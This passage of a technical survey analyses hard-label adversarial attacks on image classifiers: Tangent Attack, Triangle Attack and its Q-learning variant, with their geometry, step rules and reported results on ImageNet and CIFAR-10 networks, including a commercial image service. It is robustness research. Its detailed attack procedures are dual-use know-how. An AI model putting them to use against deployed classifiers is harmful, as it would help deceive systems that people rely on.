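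With $L = 1$ and a ratio of 1.5, the tangent point in the example is $(0.38, 0.82)$ and the new distance on a flat boundary is 4.13. The taller shape loses about half of Tangent Attack's advantage over HopSkipJump. With a ratio of 1.1, the new distance is 4.05.

To see what the attack gets in return, suppose that the adversarial region is a disc that touches the horizontal axis at the current boundary point $(0,0)$. The hemisphere's tangent point is inside the disc if the disc's radius is at least 0.75. The semi-ellipsoid's point, like the end of HopSkipJump's step, needs a radius of only about 0.5. The distances after one round are:

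| Adversarial region | HopSkipJump | Hemisphere | Semi-ellipsoid, ratio 1.5 | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat boundary | 4.24 | 4.01 | 4.13 | 3.00 |
| Disc of radius 2 | 4.49 | 4.42 | 4.45 | 4.40 |
| Disc of radius 1 | 4.66 | 4.71 | 4.67 | 4.66 |
| Disc of radius 0.7 | 4.78 | 4.75 (after one halving) | 4.84 | 4.75 |

The semi-ellipsoid does better than the hemisphere on the disc of radius 1, because the hemisphere's tangent point turns the search direction too far. On the smallest disc, halving the hemisphere's radius works better than changing its shape, because such a small region calls for a shorter step. Halving the radius takes only one more query. So for round bulges, the semi-ellipsoid helps only when the bulge's radius is close to the search radius.

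With the taller shape, a successful test is also no longer guaranteed to reduce the perturbation. In the example, its tangent point is 5.26 from the original image, farther than the current boundary point.

### Results on undefended models

Ma and colleagues attacked four ImageNet networks and four CIFAR-10 networks, using 1,000 correctly classified images from each dataset. They set the ratio $L/S$ to 1.1 on ImageNet and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. Tangent Attack used the same number of probes and the same binary search threshold as HopSkipJump, so the comparison isolates the effect of the step fairly well. Their released code, *TangentAttack* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2021), reads its settings from HopSkipJump's configuration file.

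The mean $\ell_2$ sizes on ImageNet were:

| Victim and goal | HopSkipJump, 1,000 queries | Hemisphere, 1,000 queries | HopSkipJump, 10,000 queries | Hemisphere, 10,000 queries | Semi-ellipsoid, 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3, targeted | 95.3 | 80.3 | 30.4 | 25.6 | 25.6 |
| Inception-v4, targeted | 93.9 | 78.7 | 31.0 | 26.0 | 25.8 |
| SENet-154, targeted | 63.5 | 55.3 | 16.3 | 13.9 | 14.0 |
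| ResNet-101, targeted | 63.1 | 58.0 | 16.9 | 15.4 | 15.6 |
| Inception-v3, untargeted | 57.3 | 52.5 | 7.97 | 7.79 | 7.62 |
| Inception-v4, untargeted | 63.7 | 58.6 | 8.91 | 8.91 | 8.68 |
| SENet-154, untargeted | 38.0 | 35.7 | 4.84 | 4.77 | 4.73 |
| ResNet-101, untargeted | 27.4 | 26.8 | 4.02 | 4.11 | 4.03 |

In targeted attacks, the hemisphere version reduced the mean by 8% to 16% at 1,000 queries and by 9% to 16% at 10,000. In untargeted attacks, it reduced the mean by 2% to 8% at 1,000 queries, but at 10,000 the results ranged from 2% better to 2% worse.

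The gains in targeted attacks did not extend to CIFAR-10. The hemisphere version's means for targeted attacks were 1% to 3% smaller than HopSkipJump's at 1,000 queries, but slightly larger on all four networks at 10,000. On PyramidNet-272, for example, the means at 10,000 were 0.406 for the hemisphere version and 0.397 for HopSkipJump.

The two shapes performed almost equally. At 10,000 queries on ImageNet, the semi-ellipsoid was ahead by 1% to 3% in untargeted attacks. In targeted attacks, the hemisphere was ahead by about 1% on two networks and level on the other two. With a ratio of 1.1 the shapes are nearly the same, so small differences are unsurprising. Ma and colleagues also varied the ratio in targeted attacks on a ResNet-50 and found that it made little difference.

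They suggest that CIFAR-10 needs the larger ratio because the ImageNet networks have flatter boundaries. But the ratio affects the results so little that this is weak evidence of a difference in flatness. Sun's estimates of curvature relative to the current distance suggest the opposite, as they are higher on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10 for both targeted and untargeted attacks.

The tangent step also works in other attacks that share HopSkipJump's loop. Ma and colleagues added it to the version of QEBA that draws noise on a small grid and enlarges it. In targeted attacks on ImageNet, the combination did worse than QEBA alone at 300 queries but reduced mean distortion by 5% to 7% at 1,000 queries and by 1% to 6% at 10,000.

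The theorem minimises straight-line distance, so it gives no reason to expect an improvement in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. Ma, Guo and colleagues, in *Appendix of Finding Optimal Tangent Points for Reducing Distortions of Hard-label Attacks*, describe the $\ell_\infty$ results as similar to HopSkipJump's. This is true of most of their comparisons, but in untargeted attacks on ResNet-101, the tangent attack's mean distortion after 10,000 queries was 0.044, compared with 0.028 for HopSkipJump.

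Later tests by other teams and on newer networks showed the same pattern, usually with smaller gains. Reza and colleagues tested the generalized version on a ResNet-50. In targeted attacks, its median was 46.6 at 2,500 queries, compared with 51.5 for HopSkipJump. By 20,000 queries, the medians were nearly equal, at 7.87 and 7.99. Untargeted results were close throughout.

In 2025, Ma and colleagues reran the hemisphere version on a ViT for their paper on surrogate models. In targeted attacks, its mean was 52.1 at 1,000 queries, compared with 61.5 for HopSkipJump, and 8.61 at 20,000 queries, compared with 8.92. The untargeted means were almost identical at 1,000 and 10,000 queries. The early lead in targeted attacks therefore seems real, but it shrinks as the attack goes on.

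### Do target regions have smoother boundaries?

Ma and colleagues suggest that the targeted results are better because the target regions are narrower and more scattered, which makes their boundaries smoother and so a better fit for the flat-boundary theorem.

The first part agrees with the narrow, sharply curved regions that Reza and colleagues plotted, but the second part does not follow from the first. The boundary of a narrow region has to curve back within the region's width, so a narrower region normally has a more sharply curved boundary.

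Sun's measurements also contradict the explanation that Tangent Attack's gains come from flat boundaries. At similar perturbation sizes, the typical curvature in the search plane was 10 to 60 times as high in targeted attacks as in untargeted ones on ImageNet, and 2 to 7 times as high on CIFAR-10. If the explanation were right, the gains should be smallest in targeted attacks on ImageNet, but they are largest there. Sun's method may exaggerate curvature, but Sun used it for both kinds of attack.

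A likelier explanation is that HopSkipJump's long early steps backfire more often in targeted attacks. Suppose that the current distance is 100 and the boundary is flat. The first round's 100 probes give an estimated normal with a cosine of about 0.02 on an ImageNet image, and HopSkipJump's first step has length 100. What happens next depends on how far away the boundary is:

| Shortest distance to the boundary | HopSkipJump, after one round | Tangent Attack, after one round |
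|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47 | 54 |
| 10 | 118 | 98 |

The long step works well when the boundary is very close to the original image, and Tangent Attack does slightly worse there because it wastes its first test. If the boundary is farther away, the long step goes too far sideways and enlarges the perturbation, which the halving loop prevents. Targeted attacks should resemble the second row more often, because the nearest image with one particular label is generally farther away than the nearest image with any wrong label.

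This would also explain the weak results on CIFAR-10. The images are so small that 100 probes give a cosine of about 0.14, which makes a step in a nearly random direction much less likely. The first few hundred queries on ImageNet are consistent with this explanation. In targeted attacks on Inception-v3, HopSkipJump's mean after 300 queries was 111.6, about the same as Boundary Attack's 111.8, while Tangent Attack's was 103.8.

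The calculation does not explain why Tangent Attack also had an early lead in untargeted attacks on the two Inception networks. Part of that lead may come from the tangent point turning the search more than a step along the estimated normal does. In high dimensions, the estimated normal is nearly perpendicular to the current direction, so a step of length $R$ along it turns the search by $\arctan(R/r_t)$, while the tangent point turns it by $\arcsin(R/r_t)$. With the starting radius $r_t/\sqrt{t}$, these angles are 35 and 45 degrees in round 2, but 14.0 and 14.5 degrees in round 16, which the attack reaches after about 5,000 queries. From then on, the two steps are practically the same.

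## Triangle search and the law of sines

Tangent Attack uses most of its queries to estimate the normal vector. Triangle Attack, like SurFree, uses none for this and instead searches a series of random planes. Wang and colleagues also removed the step of returning to the boundary between rounds. Their attack chooses each new image by setting two angles of a triangle.

### The triangle and its angles

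The original image $x$, the current adversarial image $x_t$ and the next one $x_{t+1}$ form a triangle unless they lie on one line. The two sides that meet at $x$ have lengths $r_t$ and $r_{t+1}$, the perturbation sizes before and after the step. The angle at $x$ is $\beta$, the amount by which the search direction turns. The angle at $x_{t+1}$ is $\alpha$, so the angle at $x_t$ is $180^\circ - \alpha - \beta$.

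By the law of sines, the ratio of a side to the sine of the angle opposite it is the same for all three sides. Therefore

$$r_{t+1} = r_t\,\frac{\sin(\alpha+\beta)}{\sin\alpha} = r_t\,(\cos\beta + \sin\beta\cot\alpha).$$

In any triangle, the longer of two sides faces the larger angle. The perturbation therefore shrinks exactly when $180^\circ - \alpha - \beta < \alpha$, or

$$\beta + 2\alpha > 180^\circ.$$

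If the two sides are equal, the perturbation stays the same size. This does not depend on the triangle inequality. The paper writes the distances in a general $\ell_p$ norm, but the law of sines holds only for the $\ell_2$ norm.

In any attack, every step that reduces the perturbation satisfies this condition. In the numerical example, HopSkipJump's first round moves from $(0,0)$ to $(1,0)$, with the original image at $(4,-3)$. In that triangle, $\beta$ is 8.1 degrees and $\alpha$ is 135 degrees, so $\beta + 2\alpha$ is 278 degrees. An attacker can use the condition to identify which images would be improvements if they were adversarial, but not which images are adversarial. Wang and colleagues formally state only one assumption, that some adversarial image exists within the allowed distance. Like the condition, this assumption does not restrict the boundary's shape.

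### The algorithm

The attack starts from an adversarial image near the boundary, with $\alpha$ at 90 degrees. It then repeats these steps:

1. Draw a random line through the original image, using only the lowest 10% of frequencies. The line and the direction to the current image define a plane.
2. Query the third corner of the triangle with the smallest allowed $\beta$, which is $180^\circ - 2\alpha$ or 11.25 degrees, whichever is larger. If that image keeps the original label, query its mirror image on the other side, at $-\beta$.
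3. If both fail, give up the plane and draw another.
4. Otherwise, use two steps of binary search to look for a larger $\beta$, trying both signs at each step. The upper limit is 90 degrees or $180^\circ - \alpha$, whichever is smaller.
5. After each query, raise $\alpha$ by 0.01 radians (0.57 degrees) if the image was adversarial, and lower it by 0.0005 radians (0.03 degrees) if it was not. Keep it within 0.1 radians of 90 degrees.

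The discrete cosine transform preserves lengths and angles, so a triangle drawn among the frequency coefficients has the same shape among the pixels.

The paper gives the random line a "dimension" of 3. A line has only one dimension, so this is presumably the number of frequency coefficients it combines. Success rates fell steadily as Wang and colleagues raised this number from 1 to 10, so by their results 1 would have been a better choice than 3.

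The two adjustments to $\alpha$ are unequal because most queries fail. A success raises $\alpha$ twenty times as much as a failure lowers it, so $\alpha$ falls on average when fewer than one query in 21 succeeds.

In the numerical example, suppose the random plane contains the normal vector and $\alpha$ stays at 90 degrees. The first query, at 11.25 degrees, succeeds. The binary search then tries 50.6 degrees, which also succeeds, and 70.3 degrees, which fails on both sides. These four queries reduce the perturbation size from 5 to 3.17, and the optimum is 3. CGBA's finer search would get closer to 3 but would take several times as many queries.

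The printed algorithm does not count the first successful query in each plane. If the code that produced the results does the same, the attack used somewhat more queries than reported.

### Arcs close to the circle

The inscribed-angle theorem connects this search to SurFree and CGBA. Suppose the attacker holds $\alpha$ fixed and varies $\beta$. The third corner then moves through all the points on one side from which the segment between $x$ and $x_t$ appears under the angle $\alpha$. By the theorem, these points form an arc of a circle through $x$ and $x_t$, with radius

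$$\frac{r_t}{2\sin\alpha}.$$

At $\alpha = 90^\circ$, the segment is a diameter by Thales' theorem, and the arc is the semicircle that SurFree and CGBA search. A smaller $\alpha$ gives an arc that bulges further outward, and a larger one gives a flatter arc. Since $\alpha$ stays within 5.7 degrees of a right angle, all these arcs are close to the semicircle. In the example, their highest points are 2.26 to 2.76 from the segment, compared with 2.5 for the semicircle.

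The table shows the distances in the example for the two extreme values of $\alpha$ and the middle one.

| $\alpha$ | New distance at $\beta = 30^\circ$ | $\beta$ where the arc crosses the flat boundary | Distance there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84.3° | 4.58 | 58.9° | 3.02 |
| 90° | 4.33 | 53.1° | 3.00 |
| 95.7° | 4.08 | 47.4° | 3.02 |

Changing $\alpha$ while keeping $\beta$ fixed moves the new image noticeably. But if the attacker follows each arc to the boundary, the results are almost identical.

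The third column comes from a general rule for flat boundaries. Let $\psi$ be the angle, within the plane, between the current direction and the boundary's normal, and suppose the current image is on the boundary. The line back to the original image then makes an angle of $90^\circ - \psi$ with the boundary, and an angle of $180^\circ - \alpha - \beta$ with the line to the new image. The new image is adversarial if the second angle is at least as large as the first, which means

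$$\beta \le \psi + 90^\circ - \alpha.$$

Lowering $\alpha$ therefore makes a test easier to pass at the same $\beta$, but lowering $\beta$ works slightly better. With $\alpha$ at 84.3 degrees and $\beta$ at 30 degrees, the new distance is 4.58 and the test passes only if $\psi$ is at least 24.3 degrees. For a point on the semicircle at the same distance, the minimum is 23.6 degrees. This agrees with Maho and colleagues' argument for searching the circle.

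Wang and colleagues' parameter tests also support the circle. The success rate within 1,000 queries fell when they let $\alpha$ vary more widely, up to 0.5 radians from a right angle. They do not report results for $\alpha$ fixed at a right angle, so the benefit of adapting it remains unclear.

If Triangle Attack's search path is nearly the same as SurFree's, its advantage must come mainly from other choices. One is that it uses fewer queries per plane. It abandons a bad plane after two queries, compared with six for SurFree, and refines a good one with at most four more, compared with up to ten.

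### Results within 1,000 queries

Wang and colleagues tested untargeted attacks on five convolutional networks, using 200 correctly classified ImageNet photographs. The table shows the percentage of images on which each attack reached an RMSE of 0.01 within 1,000 queries. For a 224 by 224 image, an RMSE of 0.01 is an $\ell_2$ norm of about 3.9.

| Attack | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-101 | DenseNet-121 |
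|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 13.0 | 4.0 | 12.5 | 12.0 | 10.5 |
| QEBA | 29.0 | 17.0 | 34.5 | 20.5 | 24.0 |
| GeoDA | 35.0 | 23.5 | 30.5 | 22.0 | 27.5 |
| SurFree | 39.5 | 24.5 | 36.0 | 27.0 | 29.0 |
| Triangle Attack | 44.5 | 30.0 | 51.5 | 40.0 | 43.5 |

Triangle Attack also had the highest success rate on all five networks at an RMSE of 0.05, with a lead of 1 to 14 percentage points. At 0.1, the leading attacks had nearly equal success rates because several succeeded on almost every image.

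With 200 images, a success rate near 40% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the 5-point lead on VGG-16 is weak evidence by itself. Wang and colleagues repeated that comparison with 1,000 images, and the lead over SurFree shrank to 3.2 points (39.7% against 36.5%). The leads on the last three networks, of 13 points or more, are too large to be due to chance in the choice of images.

Reza and colleagues reported less favourable results for Triangle Attack on VGG-16. After 1,000 queries, they measured a median perturbation of 7.42, compared with 6.01 for SurFree and 5.74 for GeoDA, whereas Wang and colleagues' success rate of 44.5% implies a median only a little above 3.9. On ResNet-50, Triangle Attack had the smallest median of the three, at 6.26, compared with about 8.4 for the other two.

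As described earlier, returning to the boundary in each round lowers the success rate, most clearly at the strictest threshold, an RMSE of 0.01. The flat-boundary rule suggests a second reason, besides the queries it uses: an image some way inside the adversarial region leaves room for the next turn, so a test that would fail from the boundary may succeed from there. Returning to the boundary gives up this room for an immediate gain. Wang and colleagues suggest that the return is not worthwhile for most label-only attacks, but their experiment cannot show this for attacks that estimate the normal.

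### The assumption in Proposition 1

The attack's assumption about the boundary is in its rule for adjusting $\alpha$. Wang and colleagues base this rule on their Proposition 1, which claims that, among triangles with the same $\beta$, a larger $\alpha$ gives a smaller perturbation and a smaller $\alpha$ makes it easier to find an adversarial image.

The first claim follows from the formula for $r_{t+1}$, because $\cot\alpha$ falls as $\alpha$ rises. The second claim assumes that moving outward along a ray makes an image more likely to be adversarial, because when $\beta$ is fixed, all the candidate images lie on one ray from the original image, and a smaller $\alpha$ selects a point further out. This assumption is true of a flat boundary, where a ray that enters the adversarial region never leaves it. On a real classifier, the ray may enter the adversarial region and then leave it.

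Meng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Corrections and the Leveraging of Reinforcement Learning to Enhance Triangle Attack*, draw two cases in which the rule fails. Both can be placed on the ray at $\beta = 30^\circ$ in the example, where the allowed values of $\alpha$ cover distances from 4.08 to 4.58:

- Suppose images are adversarial beyond 4.40 and also between 4.08 and 4.20, but not in the gap between. An attack that starts at 4.58 succeeds and raises $\alpha$, which moves it inward until it reaches the gap. It then fails, lowers $\alpha$ and moves out again, so it never finds the better images on the other side.
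- Suppose only the images between 4.08 and 4.20 are adversarial. An attack that starts at 4.33 fails and lowers $\alpha$. This takes it away from the adversarial images, and every further failure takes it further.

The counterexamples are valid, so Proposition 1 is not true in general, but they are weaker evidence of how often the attack fails. Meng and colleagues describe the attack as repeatedly changing $\alpha$ along one ray until the queries run out. But the published algorithm abandons a plane after two failures at the smallest $\beta$, and each failure moves the candidate on this ray by only about 0.001. The algorithm also keeps its current adversarial image, so a bad plane wastes at most two queries.

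The counterexamples also need a thin adversarial region or a narrow gap, because varying $\alpha$ over its whole allowed range moves the candidate by about $0.2\,r_t\sin\beta$. That is 10% of the current distance when $\beta$ is 30 degrees and 4% at the smallest $\beta$. Reza and colleagues' plots showed narrow regions only in targeted attacks, so the objection would matter more for a targeted version of Triangle Attack. The published experiments are untargeted.

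### Learning the angle instead

Meng and colleagues replaced the fixed rule for $\alpha$ with Q-learning, a method that learns from trial and error which action to take in each state. Here, a state is one of a list of values of $\alpha$, and the two kinds of action are to raise or lower it. The attack keeps a table of scores $Q(s,a)$, one for each action $a$ in each state $s$. After an action that leads to state $s'$ and brings a reward $R$, the standard Q-learning update is

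$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\left[R + g\,\max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right],$$

where the learning rate $\eta$ sets how fast the scores change, and the discount factor $g$ sets how much later rewards count. The attack usually takes the action with the highest score and sometimes explores another. The rest of Triangle Attack stays the same.

The paper defines the reward in two incompatible ways. Its text gives an adversarial image a reward of one divided by its $\ell_2$ distance, and any other image a reward of zero. Its printed algorithm gives an adversarial image a reward of minus that distance. Under the second definition, every success would score worse than a failure, so the first is presumably intended.

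The table can learn only which values of $\alpha$ work well on average for an image, because the state records $\alpha$ but nothing about the plane, and the attack draws a new plane after every round. It therefore cannot learn how the boundary runs in a particular direction, although Meng and colleagues argue that the method can learn the shape of the boundary in each plane. The table also starts empty for each image, so it has at most a few hundred queries to learn from.

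The new version, TARL, ran with 500 queries and the original with 1,000. On the original 200 images, TARL's success rate at an RMSE of 0.1 equaled the original's on three of the five networks and was 0.5 and 2 points lower on the other two. Meng and colleagues then tested nine ImageNet models with 1,000 images each. TARL's average success rate was 1.1 points lower than the original's at an RMSE of 0.1, 3.1 points lower at 0.05 and 4.4 points lower at 0.01.

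They conclude that TARL nearly matches Triangle Attack with half the queries. However, they did not run Triangle Attack with 500 queries, so the comparison does not show whether learning $\alpha$ helped. Triangle Attack makes most of its progress early and might have done as well with the smaller budget. When Wang and colleagues used it against Tencent's commercial image service, for instance, it reached an RMSE of 0.05 on 17 of 20 images within 500 queries, and on the same number within 1,000.

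The wider test is more informative about the original attack because it includes newer and larger models. At an RMSE of 0.05, Triangle Attack succeeded on 83% to 92% of images for the five networks from the first study, but on only 51% for ViT-L, a large transformer, and 54% for BiT-M, a large convolutional network. The transformer design alone does not explain the difference, because the smaller transformer ViT-B was about as vulnerable as the older networks, at 87%.

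### Why progress stalls

With more queries, Triangle Attack improves very little. Reza and colleagues measured the following median $\ell_2$ sizes in untargeted attacks on ImageNet.

| Attack and victim | 1,000 queries | 2,500 queries | 5,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle Attack, ResNet-50 | 6.26 | 5.58 | 5.39 | 5.03 | 4.73 |
| SurFree, ResNet-50 | 8.44 | 4.42 | 2.65 | 1.58 | 0.97 |
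| Triangle Attack, ViT | 8.86 | 7.06 | 6.24 | 6.04 | 5.65 |
| SurFree, ViT | 14.96 | 6.90 | 4.11 | 2.53 | 1.61 |

Triangle Attack is well ahead at 1,000 queries, but SurFree overtakes it by 2,500 on both networks. From 1,000 to 20,000 queries, Triangle Attack's median on ResNet-50 falls by a quarter, while SurFree's falls by almost 90%. Wang and colleagues also found limited gains from extra queries in their own tests. On ResNet-18, their attack reached an RMSE of 0.01 on 51.5% of images within 1,000 queries, but on no more than 60% within 10,000.

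They attribute the stall to the lack of gradient estimation (estimating the boundary's normal). This cannot be the whole explanation, because SurFree does not estimate normals either and keeps improving. The restriction to low frequencies is not enough to explain it either, because CGBA still reached a median of 1.41 after 10,000 queries when Reza and colleagues confined it to about 1,000 dimensions.

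A more likely cause is the lower limit of 11.25 degrees on $\beta$. By the rule for flat boundaries, a test from a boundary point can succeed only if $\psi$ is at least $\beta + \alpha - 90^\circ$. With $\beta$ at its limit, $\psi$ must be at least 11.25 degrees when $\alpha$ is 90 degrees, and at least 5.6 degrees at the most favourable $\alpha$, about 84.4 degrees. Planes with a smaller $\psi$ still contain better images, but the attack never tests them. SurFree has no such limit and makes smaller turns as failures accumulate.

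As with SurFree, the useful angles shrink as the attack advances. By the same flat-boundary calculation for a ResNet-50, $\psi$ in a typical random plane of the full image space falls below 5.6 degrees at a perturbation size of about 6, close to where the median levels off. The match is partly coincidence, since low-frequency directions usually allow larger angles and some planes are better than typical ones, but it shows that the limit on $\beta$ starts to matter at about that distance.

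The same limit on $\beta$ probably helps at the start. When $\alpha$ is 90 degrees, a success at $\beta$ = 11.25 degrees cuts the perturbation by 1.9%, so the attack does not use queries on tiny improvements while large ones are available. In their parameter studies, Wang and colleagues varied the range and rate of change of $\alpha$, but not the limit on $\beta$. Lowering that limit as the perturbation shrinks would be a simple test of this explanation.

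The paper's remedy is a combined attack, TAG, which runs Triangle Attack for the first 2,000 queries and then adds QEBA's gradient estimation. On ResNet-18, TAG reached an RMSE of 0.01 on 95% of images with 7,000 queries, while the best of the other attacks reached 92% with 9,000. Triangle Attack in effect supplies a good starting point for an attack that estimates normals.

Duwe, Münz and Hoos (2026) found the same early lead and late stall in *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision-based Attacks*, where they ran five attacks for 30,000 queries on 200 ImageNet images per network. On ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, Triangle Attack had the smallest median perturbation up to about 3,000 queries. After that, the smallest median came from their own attack, DACES, which evolves a population of perturbations. They also measured the area under the curve of perturbation size against queries, where smaller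 is better. Triangle Attack's area on ResNet-50 was 1.6 times HopSkipJump's, so its early lead did not make up for its slow progress later.

An attack can also stall in a local optimum, where no small change of direction reduces the perturbation although a better direction exists elsewhere. *TtBA* (Wang et al., 2025), by a different group from Triangle Attack, treats this as a central problem in choosing a perturbation's direction and includes a way to detect and escape such points. Triangle Attack has no such check, and because it never turns by less than 11.25 degrees, it can stop improving even where smaller turns would still help.

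## Comparisons between attacks, and what the geometry contributes

Triangle Attack uses the same triangles in any space, but its results depend heavily on which space it searches. On ResNet-18, it reached an RMSE of 0.01 on 51.5% of images when Wang and colleagues restricted it to the lowest 10% of frequencies, but on only 3.0% when they ran it directly on pixel values.

The attack probably fails here partly because the limit on its smallest turn tends to stall it in the full pixel space before it reaches this threshold.

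### How much the low-frequency subspace contributes

The effects of the geometry and the subspace are easier to separate for GeoDA, because Rahmati and colleagues ran it with and without the subspace, alongside a HopSkipJump that searched all the pixel values. At 1,000 queries on a ResNet-50, switching from HopSkipJump to GeoDA in the full space reduced the median perturbation from 14.56 to 11.76, or by 19%. Restricting GeoDA to the subspace reduced it to 8.16, a further 31%. At 20,000 queries, nearly all of the improvement came from the search along the normal.

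CGBA depends on the subspace even more. In Reza and colleagues' test, shrinking the subspace from 84,672 to 2,352 dimensions more than halved CGBA's median perturbation at 1,000 queries. At 10,000 queries the subspace's size mattered much less, and the smallest subspace did slightly worse than one of 9,408 dimensions, probably because it excludes some of the smallest perturbations.

On ResNet-50, CGBA's main results have medians of 6.03 and 0.86 at these two budgets. These are close to the 5.29 and 0.88 for 9,408 dimensions, which suggests that CGBA ran in a subspace of about that size. The standard versions of HopSkipJump and Tangent Attack search all the pixel values, so CGBA's lead over them comes partly from the subspace.

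QEBA is HopSkipJump with probes drawn from a subspace, so comparing the two gives an estimate of how large that part is. Xu and colleagues tested all four attacks against Inception-v4 on 1,000 ImageNet images and measured these mean $\ell_2$ sizes.

| Attack | Space searched | Untargeted, 2,000 queries | Untargeted, 10,000 queries | Targeted, 2,000 queries | Targeted, 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
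| HopSkipJump | All pixel values | 44.5 | 11.7 | 79.0 | 19.5 |
| Tangent Attack | All pixel values | 42.2 | 11.7 | 62.0 | 17.3 |
| QEBA | Subspace | 16.5 | 3.7 | 58.3 | 9.3 |
| CGBA-H | Subspace | 15.1 | 4.1 | 56.3 | 11.6 |

In untargeted attacks with 2,000 queries, the subspace accounts for the fall in the mean from 44.5 to 16.5, and CGBA-H's use of the arc accounts for the further fall to 15.1. QEBA and CGBA-H may have used subspaces of different sizes, so the comparison is imperfect, but the arc clearly contributes less than the subspace. At the largest query budgets, CGBA-H does worse than QEBA. On Swin, a transformer network, the three means at 2,000 queries were 45.9, 31.1 and 29.2.

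Geometry helps most early in targeted attacks. Tangent Attack differs from HopSkipJump only in its step, and after 2,000 queries its mean distortion was 22% lower than HopSkipJump's on Inception-v4 and 20% lower on Swin. By 20,000 queries, it was 11% lower on Inception-v4 and no lower on Swin.

The subspace also helps attacks that use none of these constructions. In untargeted attacks on Inception-v4, ARS-OPT, proposed by Xu and colleagues, had a mean of 46.6 after 2,000 queries in the full space and 25.0 in a subspace of 9,408 dimensions. After 10,000 queries, the means were 9.3 and 3.9.

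Small images seem to benefit less from low-frequency noise. *DeltaBound Attack* (Rossi, 2022) tested an attack for budgets of 1,000 queries on CIFAR-10, and the mean perturbation was 0.79 with either ordinary or low-frequency noise.

### Why published rankings disagree

Most of these comparisons come from papers that propose one of the attacks compared, and the same baseline can perform very differently from one paper to the next. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* reports that HopSkipJump found perturbations with an $\ell_2$ size below 5 for only 10% of images on ResNet-50 within 5,000 queries. At that budget, Chen and colleagues had measured a median size of 2.30 and Rahmati and colleagues a median of 4.01, so more than half of the images in each of their tests were below 5.

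Tangent Attack succeeded on 61.5% of images in the same test. Its different step cannot explain so large a gap from HopSkipJump, since Ma and colleagues found that the two were within about 2% of each other in untargeted attacks at 10,000 queries. Something in the set-up probably lowered HopSkipJump's result.

SurFree's results also vary. Its mean $\ell_2$ perturbation size after 10,000 queries was 2.72 on a ResNet-18 in its own paper but 13.8 on Inception-v4 in the test by Xu and colleagues. Inception-v4 takes larger images (299 by 299 pixels), but at equal RMSE the extra pixels raise the $\ell_2$ size by a factor of only 1.33. Xu and colleagues list SurFree as run without dimension reduction, whereas its usual version keeps half the DCT coefficients and adapts the noise to the image's texture.

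Agreement between papers can also be misleading. Xu and colleagues report the same means for HopSkipJump and GeoDA on Inception-v4 at 2,000 queries as Ma and colleagues' earlier paper on surrogate models. The papers share several authors and apparently some of the same runs, so the second result is not an independent replication of the first.

The starting point matters most when an attack can make few queries. On a ResNet-50, *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* compared several ways to choose the first direction. The mean distance to the boundary was 49.4 along Gaussian noise, 55.2 towards an image of another class, and 28.9 along the paper's own low-frequency pattern. An attack that starts at 28.9 therefore has an advantage that does not come from its later steps. Maho and colleagues removed this advantage by giving every attack the same starting image,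 as did Xu and colleagues in their targeted tests.

Attacks are also hard to compare because papers define success differently. *Back in Black*, a survey by Mahmood, Rathbun and their co-authors, compiles the published results of 20 black-box attacks, seven of which use only labels, without rerunning the attacks. It records whether each paper required a wrong label, a query budget and a distance limit. QEBA and SurFree required all three, HopSkipJump had no distance limit, and RayS had no fixed budget. The survey lists GeoDA and qFool as fixing only the number of queries, because their papers report median distances instead of success rates.

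Two success rates are comparable only if the limits on perturbation size also match. The survey describes SurFree as the most query-efficient of the attacks with all three conditions, with 90% success on ResNet-18 after 500 queries. It reports at least 80% success for QEBA after 10,000 queries, at a limit of 0.001. If that limit is a mean squared error, it corresponds to an $\ell_2$ size of about 12.3. SurFree had reached a size of 10 on only 44% of images after 500 queries, so its 90% success rate must be for a much looser limit.

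Several of these papers test on samples of 200 images, which makes rankings unreliable when attacks have similar results. In the January 2026 test on DenseNet-121, HopSkipJump's success rate was 8.0% with 500 queries and 5.5% with 1,000. An attack that succeeds within 500 queries has also succeeded within 1,000, so the two rates must come from different runs or settings.

Xu and colleagues report mean distances, while Reza and colleagues report medians. If an attack leaves one image in ten at a distance of 40, those images add 4 to the mean but barely affect the median. An attack that often stalls therefore looks worse in Xu and colleagues' paper, even if its typical result is the same.

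The ranking of the attacks can reverse as the query budget grows. On Inception-v4, GeoDA's mean was much smaller than Sign-OPT's at 2,000 queries (20.1 against 48.2) but slightly larger at 10,000. On Swin, GeoDA's mean at 10,000 queries was 19.1, the highest of all the attacks tested.

### Searching over directions

The main rival approach does not start from a shape for the boundary. It treats the distance to the boundary as a function of direction and minimises that function:

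$$\min_v\; g(v), \qquad g(v) = \min\left\{\lambda > 0 : \phi\left(x + \lambda\,\frac{v}{\|v\|_2}\right) = 1\right\}.$$

OPT, from 2019, estimates the gradient of $g$ with finite differences. It draws a random vector $n$, measures $g(v + \tau n)$ and $g(v)$ for a small $\tau$, and multiplies $n$ by the difference divided by $\tau$. Each measurement of $g$ requires a binary search.

Sign-OPT, its successor, uses only the sign of the difference, which takes one query to find. It tests the image at the current distance $g(v)$ in the new direction. If that image is adversarial, the boundary is at least as near in the new direction. The attack typically does this for 200 random vectors, sums them, each multiplied by its sign, and uses the result to update $v$.

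In the numerical example, the boundary is flat and 3 units above the original image, so the distance to it along a direction at an angle $\theta$ to the vertical is $g = 3/\cos\theta$. The current direction has $\theta = 53.1$ degrees and $g = 5$. If the attacker turns it 5.7 degrees towards the vertical and moves 5 units from the original image, the result is 0.38 above the boundary, so the new direction is better, with $g = 4.43$. Turning the same amount the other way puts the result 0.41 below the boundary.

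These queries are very similar to the probes in HopSkipJump and CGBA. They test images close to the current boundary point, and on a flat boundary they estimate the part of the normal perpendicular to $v$. As in CGBA, the current direction and this estimate define a plane. The best direction in that plane is also the same as in CGBA, and it meets the boundary at a distance of $r/\|w_P\|$.

The circle therefore adds no information about the boundary. It saves queries because, if the boundary is flat, one binary search along the arc finds the correct turn, whereas a direction search has to try several turns and measure $g$ for each. If a direction search tries five turns at ten queries each, a round with 200 probes takes 250 queries, compared with about 218 for an arc search. The arc search saves 13% of the queries, far less than a good subspace can save.

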